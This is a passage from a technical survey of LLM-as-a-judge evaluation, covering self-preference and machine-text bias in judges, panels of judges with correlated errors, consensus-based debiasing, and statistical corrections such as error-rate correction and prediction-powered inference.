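- The reasoning prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
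- The order swap runs the plain prompt twice with the texts reversed, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree.
- The combined strategy puts the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt and adds the order swap.

In all of them the judge states its verdict freely, so the comparison tests rubrics as prompts and not as fixed scoring rules.

Five judges evaluated 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, and about 200 from LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the judge's agreement with the correct labels. An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

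| Judge | MT-Bench: rubric | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: rubric | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.0 | +7.3* | +11.5* | 0.0 | +13.0* | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.2 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −8.0 | +4.0 | −13.0* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +2.0 | +7.5* | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

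Five judges and four strategies give 20 comparisons on each benchmark. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance if no strategy worked. Soumik used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

On MT-Bench, five gains were significant in a regression before the correction, and three remained significant after it. Under McNemar's test, a stricter paired test, only the two gains from the combined strategy were significant. The rubric prompt alone produced no significant gain on either benchmark. It may still have a small benefit that went undetected, because 400 pairs are only enough to reliably detect differences of at least about 4 to 5 points.

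Ties explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. On MT-Bench, human raters called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. On LLMBar, one text is always better, so every tie is an error. Used alone, the order swap lowered agreement there for all five judges. More ties don't explain Claude Sonnet 4's improvement on MT-Bench, because it declared fewer ties with the combined strategy than with the plain prompt.

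Soumik also checked whether the prompts changed how strongly the judges preferred longer answers. A model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The score works like the one for Markdown and is positive when the judge prefers the longer version.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
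| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The combined strategy increased the preference for longer text in four of the five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, which improved most on MT-Bench. Each change is imprecise because the test used only 50 pairs. Criteria such as completeness and reasoning depth may reward extra words, but the reasoning prompt alone produced most of the shift for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so the rubric cannot be the main cause. However, the reasoning prompt reduced the preference for Markdown in Claude Sonnet 4 (from 0.68 to 0.49) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.76 to 0.60).

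These results provide little evidence about the preference for machine-written text, because MT-Bench compares models with each other and the paper does not report who wrote LLMBar's texts. If an evaluation compares long machine texts with shorter human ones, a prompt that strengthens the judge's preference for length will increase the machine texts' advantage.

### Self-preference when criteria stand alone

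Neither Yang and colleagues nor Soumik tested criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* did so with twelve models, each acting as both writer and judge. The judge reads a single text and decides whether it meets a criterion, yes or no. The measure starts from the false-pass rate:

O(j, g) = (criteria that g's texts fail but judge j passes) / (all criteria that g's texts fail)

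The self-preference ratio is the judge's false-pass rate for its own texts, O(j, j), divided by its average rate for models outside its family. A ratio of 2 means the judge overlooks failures in its own texts twice as often as in theirs. Because both rates come from the same judge, general leniency cancels out.

The study used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests, and each test became a criterion that the judge had to assess by reading the code. HealthBench has human-written criteria, some of them subjective, for medical conversations. The table shows the ratios for six of the judges, and an asterisk marks each ratio whose 95% interval excludes 1.

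| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |

A ratio as high as GPT-5's 20 can occur even when both error rates are small. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. Overall, GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly.

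A strong programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio even without bias. The study therefore grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4 in the three hardest groups. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio remained high in the easier groups but fell to 1.13 in the hardest, where its self-preference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

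Both IFEval and LiveCodeBench have objective criteria, yet the bias is far larger on LiveCodeBench, probably because the judge can find a comma by looking at the text but has to work out what a program will do. A model that made a mistake when writing the code may repeat it when predicting the result. Mahbub and Feng suspected a similar problem, a shared belief, when paraphrasing failed to remove self-preference.

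#### How the judge receives the criteria

On IFEval, nine of the judges also compared texts in pairs, checked all the criteria at once and estimated the fraction of criteria met. Self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison, perhaps because a judge can recognize its own text more easily when it appears next to another. Checking criteria separately was not reliably better than asking for the overall fraction, and it led to slightly more self-preference than presenting all the criteria together. The study suggests that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure in its own text.

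Additional reasoning showed no sign of reducing the ratio either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 92% of the IFEval criteria correctly at low, medium and high reasoning effort, up from 84% at the default setting, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting. The intervals are wide, so the evidence for an increase is weak.

#### Which criteria are most affected

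The study used HealthBench to compare different kinds of criteria. It fitted a regression to predict when a judge will be too generous, controlling for the judge's leniency and the difficulty of each conversation, and estimated how much each property of a criterion added to the judge's generosity towards its own text.

Self-preference was stronger for criteria on communication, global health and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy, and it was relatively low for criteria that check whether the answer followed instructions. Negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault, also increased it, though less than those first three topics did. A judge can favour its own answer on a negative criterion just by overlooking the fault.

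The effect on final scores was large enough to change a ranking. Compared with its usual strictness, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11. These texts had no human verdicts, so the study used a majority vote of five models as the reference. The five included one from each judge's family, which probably hides some of the bias. When the study left GPT-5's family out of the vote, GPT-5's HealthBench ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

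Testing a judge for machine-text preference requires both human and machine texts. An evaluator can have people identify the criteria each text fails, then compare how often the judge wrongly passes those failures in the two groups. Suppose the judge passes 30% of the failures in machine texts and 20% of those in human texts. With 100 failures of each kind, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of 12 points, so the test needs at least 150 of each to detect it. The evaluator should also compare how often the judge fails criteria that the texts meet, since a judge can disadvantage human writers that way too.

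### Choosing the criteria

The evidence favours criteria that the judge can check by pointing to something in the text. The examples below, except for the code, are for an evaluation of medical advice.

| Type of criterion | Example | Room for preference |
|---|---|---|
| A script can check it | The answer has fewer than 300 words | None, if the script decides |
| The text contains a specific item | The answer gives the maximum daily dose | Small |
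| The judge has to work out a result | The code passes this test | Large for some judges, unless the test can be run |
| The criterion describes a fault | The answer omits an important warning | Larger than for a positive criterion |
| The criterion concerns manner | The answer communicates clearly and kindly | Among the largest |

The ratings in the middle rows come from tests of self-preference, and their order could differ in tests that compare human and machine text. Criteria about manner will probably do badly there too, because they concern the wording itself.

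Broad criteria can often be broken into specific ones. "The summary presents the candidate well" lets the judge reward a familiar style, while "the summary names a previous job" and "the summary states the years of experience" do not. The judge can also quote the passage that meets each criterion, so that a script can check that the quote appears in the text. None of these studies tested quoting, but this check would at least catch a judge that credits a text with something the text does not contain.

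The study of rubrics also identified weak criteria by how often the judges disagreed on them, and self-preference on IFEval fell after those criteria were removed. This filter will miss a preference that all the judges share, so an evaluator comparing human and machine text should look for criteria on which the judge disagrees with people.

Specific criteria also miss some of what makes writing good. Under a rubric that covers only facts, a dull essay scores as high as a good one with the same facts, and a writer gets no credit for an excellent but unexpected point. When the quality of the writing matters, the rubric needs some criteria for style, even though they may favor machine text. Scoring these separately shows how much of the machine text's lead depends on them and lets human raters concentrate on that part.

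## Panels of judges from different model families

An evaluator can also use a panel, in which several judges assess the texts separately and a script combines their verdicts by vote or average. Models from different developers have partly different biases, so combining their verdicts should cancel some of the error. This works for self-preference and family preference, but not for a preference that all the judges share.

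### What averaging and voting cancel

Suppose every judge adds 10 points to any machine text and another 15 to text from its own family. On a panel of three families, a text from one of them gets 25 extra points from one judge and 10 from each of the others, an average of 15. With k families on the panel, the average bias is

10 + 15/k

A panel's average preference for machine-written text falls to 13 points with judges from five model families and 11.5 with ten, but never below 10. If the judges come only from families that wrote none of the texts, the preference is 10 points whatever the size of the panel. The same 10-point limit holds when developers use a panel's average as a reward in training.

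If the panel includes a judge from the model family of every system under test, all of those systems get the same bonus of 15/k, and their ranking against each other is fair. A system from any other developer does not get that bonus, and a human text gets neither the bonus nor the shared 10 points.

In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, combining the five judges into a panel would have removed very little of the preference for machine-written text, because they shared nearly all of it.

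In pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can report either the share of judges that pick a text or only the majority's choice. The majority vote can exaggerate a shared preference. If every judge picks the machine text in 70% of equally good pairs, the average share is 70% for a panel of any size. But if the judges vote independently, the majority picks the machine text in 78% of pairs with three judges and 90% with nine. Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for panels, relies on the same arithmetic, since nine independent judges that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 90% of the time.

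### Three small judges instead of one large one

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, argued for panels when GPT-4 was the usual judge. They combined three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On questions with a reference answer, each judge marked a response right or wrong and the majority decided. On open-ended prompts from Chatbot Arena, they averaged the judges' scores.

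The first three columns show agreement with human annotators on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The last column shows the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
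| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every measure and cost seven to eight times less. But its lead over its best member was small, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result was partly due to the prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

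To measure bias, Verga and colleagues compared each system's accuracy as scored by the judge with its accuracy as scored by people. Across two sets of harder questions that take several searches to answer, the differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. A low standard deviation means that the panel's error was similar for each system, but it would be just as low if the panel overrated all of them by 10 points. Every answer came from a model, so the test could not detect a preference for machine text over human text.

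### Correlated errors and the effective number of judges

Adding judges reduces random error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A formula from survey sampling expresses this as the effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. An average over the panel is as noisy as an average over n_eff independent judges. If ρ is zero, n_eff equals k. Otherwise it can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

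Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

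The panel labelled 72.0% of the sentences correctly. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but finding the best judge requires human labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

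Judges from different families made correlated mistakes almost as often as judges from the same family, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

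Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among newer models. Their panels judged pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The table compares four of these panels with Kohli's, which judged pairs from an earlier version of the benchmark.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority correct |
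|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's seven families | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from three developers, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Difficult pairs do not seem to explain much of this, because the average correlation among the six frontier judges barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. A frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, which is why mixing them gives the highest effective number. The mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models on these pairs. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading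 models were weaker and the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

A high effective number is therefore no reason to add weak judges, but dropping a redundant strong one can help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on Kohli's three tasks. They took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, while their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%. Finding these replacements required human labels.

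#### Counting votes in a significance test

Correlated errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but these are far from 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested each sample in two ways, counting every vote separately or counting each pair once. In one category of RewardBench, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference only when every vote counted separately. In the mathematics category, this happened in at most 2% of samples. The margins of error for the raw gap and the quality-adjusted gap should therefore use the number of pairs as the sample size, however many judges vote on each.

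#### Shared bias and effective judges

The effective number describes random error and can miss a constant bias. The average squared error of a panel's scores has two parts:

squared error = (average bias)² + variance of the averaged errors

Adding judges to a panel reduces the variance of its average score but not the bias that all the judges share. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.4, and all the judges share a bias of 10 points. Averaging the scores of nine judges reduces the standard deviation to about 14 points and leaves the bias at 10.

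None of these studies measured machine-text preference. An evaluator with matched pairs and human choices can check a panel for it by counting the pairs where people prefer the human text but every judge picks the machine text. No vote or weighted average of those judges can correct these errors. If they are much more common than unanimous errors in the other direction, the judges share a preference for machine text.

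Judges also share factual mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A panel of such judges therefore does not remove the advantage that shared errors give to machine text.

### The résumé study's panel

Xu and colleagues tested panels of judges on human and machine text. They added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, to each large judge and took the majority vote. They chose the small models for their weak self-preference. When the large judge was Llama 3.3 70B, all three judges belonged to the same family, so diversity of families can't explain that panel's result.

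The table gives the adjusted gaps in points. Its last column shows what would happen if two coin flips replaced the small models' votes, and is not from the study.

| Large judge | Alone | With two small models | With two coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 23 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 29 | 36 |

If a panel has one large judge and two judges that choose by coin flip, the two random judges agree on half the pairs and outvote the large judge. They favour the human and the machine text equally often, so these pairs have no gap. On the other half, the random judges split and the large judge's vote decides, with its usual preference. The panel's gap is therefore half the large judge's, even though the random judges add only noise.

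The small models reduced the gap more than coin flips would, possibly because they agreed with each other more often. If neither small model favours machine text, the panel's gap is the large judge's gap multiplied by the share of pairs on which the small models disagree. Disagreement on 29% to 40% of pairs would produce the reported figures. The small models could agree this often if they tended to choose by position, as Llama 3.2 3B did in tests by Yang and colleagues. Two judges that always chose the first summary would outvote the large judge on every pair, reducing the gap to zero.

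The small models may also have preferred the human summaries to the large models' summaries. Their small adjusted gaps don't show whether they did, because those gaps come from comparisons with the small models' own summaries.

Noise lowers accuracy too. In the worked example of 200 pairs, the judge agreed with people in 90% of the pairs where they preferred the machine text and 43% of those where they preferred the human text. Adding two judges that vote at random changes these rates to 70% and 47%. The quality-adjusted gap falls from 47 points to 23, but overall agreement with people drops from 69% to about 60%.

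If a and b are the two agreement rates, a + b − 1 distinguishes noise from a real correction. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, it falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17, and so does the gap. A remedy that removes the preference would shrink the gap while leaving a + b − 1 unchanged or raising it. Xu and colleagues do not report their panel's accuracy, so its lower gap could be mostly noise. An evaluator should report both a panel's bias and its accuracy, and should test each judge alone before adding it.

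### Weighting the judges without human labels

Several methods replace the simple vote with a statistical model of the judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves and gives reliable judges more weight. It also points out that if the model of the judges is wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong result. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, raise the same concern about methods that treat dependent judges as independent. When most judges share a preference, the one judge that agrees with people can appear unreliable and receive less weight.

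In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from what they call confounders, the other things that judges respond to, such as length and style. Their method for numerical grades has four steps.

1. Collect the grades of all the judges for all the texts and compute the inverse of their covariance matrix. This shows which judges' grades are related after accounting for the other judges.
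2. Split this matrix into S − L. S contains direct links between particular judges, and L contains the influence of hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Take the strongest factor in L as quality and treat the rest as confounders.
4. Weight each judge by how strongly its grades reflect the quality factor.

A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

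The third step is a problem when judges prefer machine-written text, because the strongest factor may be that preference rather than quality. If half the texts are machine-written and every judge adds b points to them, the preference produces a variance of b²/4, which exceeds the variance of quality once b is more than twice the standard deviation of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated texts where the assumption may fail. They also suggest choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly, but a preference shared by all the judges would meet that criterion too.

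Quality and preference cannot be separated at all if the preference is equally strong in every judge, because the grades then contain only the sum of the two. The length regression could not correct for authorship for the same reason. CARE's mathematical guarantee for numerical grades does not cover this case because it assumes that quality and confounders affect the judges in different patterns.

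More complex aggregation has also brought little improvement in practice. Two established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to train a program to choose among four ways of combining votes. It chose the plain majority vote on all eight datasets of factual claims.

### UDA and the limits of consensus

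Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use the consensus of a panel to adjust each judge. Their method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each judge keeps its own rating for every system and updates it after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K·(r − p)

Here r is 1 if the judge picks the system and 0 if it doesn't, p is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and K is the step size. In ordinary Elo, K is fixed (32 in this study). UDA changes both K and r for each comparison.

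1. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. A program turns this answer and the two competing answers into vectors and measures how similar they are. A strong resemblance between one competitor and the judge's own answer is a possible sign of self-preference.
3. A small neural network uses these measurements to choose K and to replace the verdict r with a value between 0 and 1. A suspicious verdict can then count for less.
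4. During training, the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the consensus, which is the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 verdicts from ten models on each other's answers, then tested it on 100 new prompts with human preference labels.

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human ratings |
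|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, average judge | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA, average judge | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Consensus of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

UDA made the average judge agree more closely with the other judges and with people. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten systems to rate, and a single correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.95. The plain consensus did better than UDA, so averaging the ratings is the better choice for someone who can run all ten judges. UDA could still be useful to someone who trains the network once and then runs a single judge.

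The third row shows why agreement among judges is a poor measure of success. Without information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more with each other, but their correlation with human judgments fell below that of ordinary Elo.

Consensus cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share, because the bias is part of the consensus. If judge j rates a machine text at q + b + c_j, where q is its quality, b is the shared preference and c_j is the judge's own bias, the consensus is q + b + c̄, with c̄ the average of the individual biases. The difference between the judge and the consensus is

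(q + b + c_j) − (q + b + c̄) = c_j − c̄

The shared preference b cancels, so the network does not correct it. In the earlier example with biases of 25, 10 and 10 points, full agreement would put all three judges at 15. The judge with the family bonus would improve, and the other two would get worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias held by most of the judges. Genii, which trains judges by group polling, also relies on agreement among models.

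Every answer in the UDA experiment came from a model, so a preference for machine text would have favored all ten systems equally and left their ranking unchanged. If a human writer entered the same tournament, the preference would lower that writer's rating under every judge, and the judges' close agreement would make the low rating look reliable.

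## Correcting judge scores with human ratings

Human ratings provide the outside evidence that a panel of judges lacks. People rate a small part of the material, and the evaluator uses the differences between their ratings and the judge's to correct the judge's results on the rest. The items that both the people and the judge have rated form the calibration set.

Error-rate correction and prediction-powered inference both correct an average, such as a win rate. Multicalibration corrects the judge's verdict on each pair but needs far more human ratings.

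### Error-rate correction

Epidemiologists have long used this method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Let θ be the share of pairs in which people prefer the machine text, which is the number the evaluator wants. Let a be the judge's rate of agreement with people on those pairs, and b its rate of agreement on the pairs where people prefer the human text. The judge picks the machine text correctly in a share a·θ of all pairs and by mistake in a share (1 − b)·(1 − θ). Its observed machine win rate p is the sum of the two:

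p = a·θ + (1 − b)·(1 − θ) = (a + b − 1)·θ + (1 − b)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the judge in the worked example of 200 pairs, a is 90% and b is 43.3%. If it picks the machine text in 70% of a new set of pairs, the corrected rate is 0.133/0.333, or 40%, which means people would choose the human text more often.

The size of the correction depends on the true win rate.

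| People prefer the machine text | This judge picks the machine text |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 85% | 85% |
| 100% | 90% |

Subtracting a fixed number of points would be wrong because the judge overstates the machine text's win rate by 30 points when the true rate is 40%, but is correct on average when it is 85%.

#### Effect of the small denominator

The correction divides by 0.333 because the judge compresses a range of 100 points into 33, so an error of one point in the observed win rate becomes an error of three points in the corrected rate. Errors in a and b grow in the same way. The estimate of b comes from only 90 pairs and has a standard error of about 5 points. Lowering b by one standard error gives a corrected win rate of 29%, and raising it by one gives 48%.

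The variance of the corrected rate combines all three sources of error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ²·a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here n is the number of pairs that only the judge has rated. In the calibration set, people prefer the machine text in m₁ pairs and the human text in m₀. With 10,000 judged pairs and the 200 calibration pairs, the standard error is 10 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 60%. If people had instead rated 200 of the new pairs, the standard error would have been 3.5 points. For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues improve the interval by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts used to calculate each agreement rate.

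Statisticians call a + b − 1 Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by the average of a and b, which ranks them in the same order as J. A judge with a higher J needs less correction, and the corrected result is more precise.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They used 10% of the pairs for calibration and compared the corrected win rates of six models with people's votes on the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. All the texts came from models, so the test did not compare machine-written text with human writing.

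#### When the error rates change

The formula still works when people prefer the machine text more or less often in the new pairs than in the calibration set, as long as the rates a and b stay the same. A judge makes more mistakes when two texts are close in quality, so a better or worse writing model can change both rates. An old calibration set can also become useless if the texts change in response to the judge's scores.

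*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this with an extension that allows different error rates for different kinds of output. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's error rates in a significance test rather than to correct an average score. The test suits an evaluator who has to decide whether a system meets a standard and wants to limit the risk of passing one that does not.

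### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, measures the judge's average error directly. It starts with the judge's mean score on many items and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a few:

estimate = mean judge score on N unrated items + mean of (human − judge) on n rated items

Suppose a judge picks the machine text in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 300 pairs, chosen at random from the same collection, the judge picks the machine text in 72% and people pick it in 45%. The judge's rate is 27 points higher than the human rate on the rated pairs, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.27, or 43%. The same formula works for grades, because it only requires subtracting the human ratings from the judge's.

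The standard error depends mainly on how much the human and judge scores differ from pair to pair:

standard error = √(variance of judge scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n)

If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.6, the standard error is 0.035. The 300 human ratings alone give an estimate of 45% with a standard error of 0.029, so including the judge makes the estimate less precise. With this many judged pairs, PPI helps only if the differences vary less than the human ratings, which have a standard deviation of 0.50 here.

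#### Tuning the weight

A weight λ prevents a poor judge from making the result worse:

weighted estimate = λ · (PPI estimate) + (1 − λ) · (human mean)

The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. It is zero if the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human scores. In the example, the weight is about 0.21, which gives an estimate of 44.6% with a standard error of 0.028. Combining the 300 human ratings with the 10,000 machine verdicts is therefore about as precise as using 312 human ratings alone.

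*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with another method, DSL, on four datasets of short texts. On average, both gave estimates closer to the reference result than those from a small number of expert labels alone. DSL did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets.

#### Separate corrections for human and machine texts

When a judge grades texts one at a time, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves its preference for machine-written text in place. For example, if people give human and machine texts an average of 6 out of 10 each, but the judge gives human texts 6.5 and machine texts 7.5, its scores are one point too high on average across equal numbers of both. Subtracting one point from every score gives averages of 5.5 and 6.5, so the gap remains. Calculating the error separately for each kind of text,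 and subtracting 0.5 from the human texts and 1.5 from the machine texts, brings both averages to 6.

Each system under test also needs its own correction if the judge favors some systems' writing over others'. Pairwise comparisons with human text then require a separate set of human-rated pairs for each system.

#### Choosing between PPI and error-rate correction

The two methods can give different estimates from the same data. In the set of 200 pairs, people preferred the machine text in 55% and the judge picked it in 75%, a difference of 20 points. If the judge picks the machine text in 70% of new pairs, the estimated share in which people would prefer it is 50% with PPI and 40% with error-rate correction.

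The choice between PPI and error-rate correction depends on how the evaluator obtained the calibration set. If the rated pairs are a random sample of the pairs under evaluation, PPI with a tuned weight is more precise. If they come from an earlier evaluation, people may prefer the machine text at a different rate in the new pairs, and Lee and colleagues show that this difference biases PPI even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Error-rate correction is then better, but only if there is good reason to think those error rates have not changed. Rating a new random sample is safer than assuming that either the preference rate or the error rates have stayed the same.

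### How many ratings are needed

The table shows how many human ratings are needed for a 95% margin of error of 5 points, assuming that people prefer the machine text in 40% of pairs, judge verdicts are unlimited, and the calibration sample is random. Without the judge, about 370 human ratings would be needed.

| Judge's agreement with people (machine text better / human text better) | Error-rate correction | PPI | PPI with tuned weight |
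|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 43% | 2,540 | 450 | 320 |
| 80% / 80% | 680 | 300 | 240 |
| 90% / 90% | 220 | 150 | 140 |
| 95% / 95% | 90 | 80 | 70 |

The biased judge in the first row saves about 50 ratings at best, and with error-rate correction it would need nearly seven times as many ratings as using no judge. When a judge is equally accurate in both directions and the texts are evenly matched, it must be right at least 85.4% of the time for error-rate correction to beat human ratings alone. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

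The choice of calibration pairs also matters for error-rate correction. Lee and colleagues suggest rating about ten pairs of each kind first, then concentrating on the kind that contributes more to the error. Their rule for dividing the ratings assumes an accurate judge. For the biased judge in the example, the variance formula suggests rating about 2.5 times as many pairs where people prefer the human text as pairs where they prefer the machine text, which lowers the standard error from 10 points to 9. But the evaluator doesn't know which kind a pair is until people have rated it, and choosing pairs with an obvious winner would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

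#### The limit on savings from a judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much any unbiased correction can save. With random sampling and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human rating is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ratings, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 ratings worth 400, and a correlation of 0.71 makes them worth about 600.

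Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system it evaluates succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can save at most half of the human ratings. For example, if a system answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge could be right 90% of the time by marking every answer as correct, without identifying any of the wrong ones.

This condition rarely holds when comparing human and machine text, because the system's score is its win rate, which may be near 50%. The general formula still applies, and it shows that when the texts are evenly matched, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right in more than 85.4% of pairs to save more than half of the human ratings.

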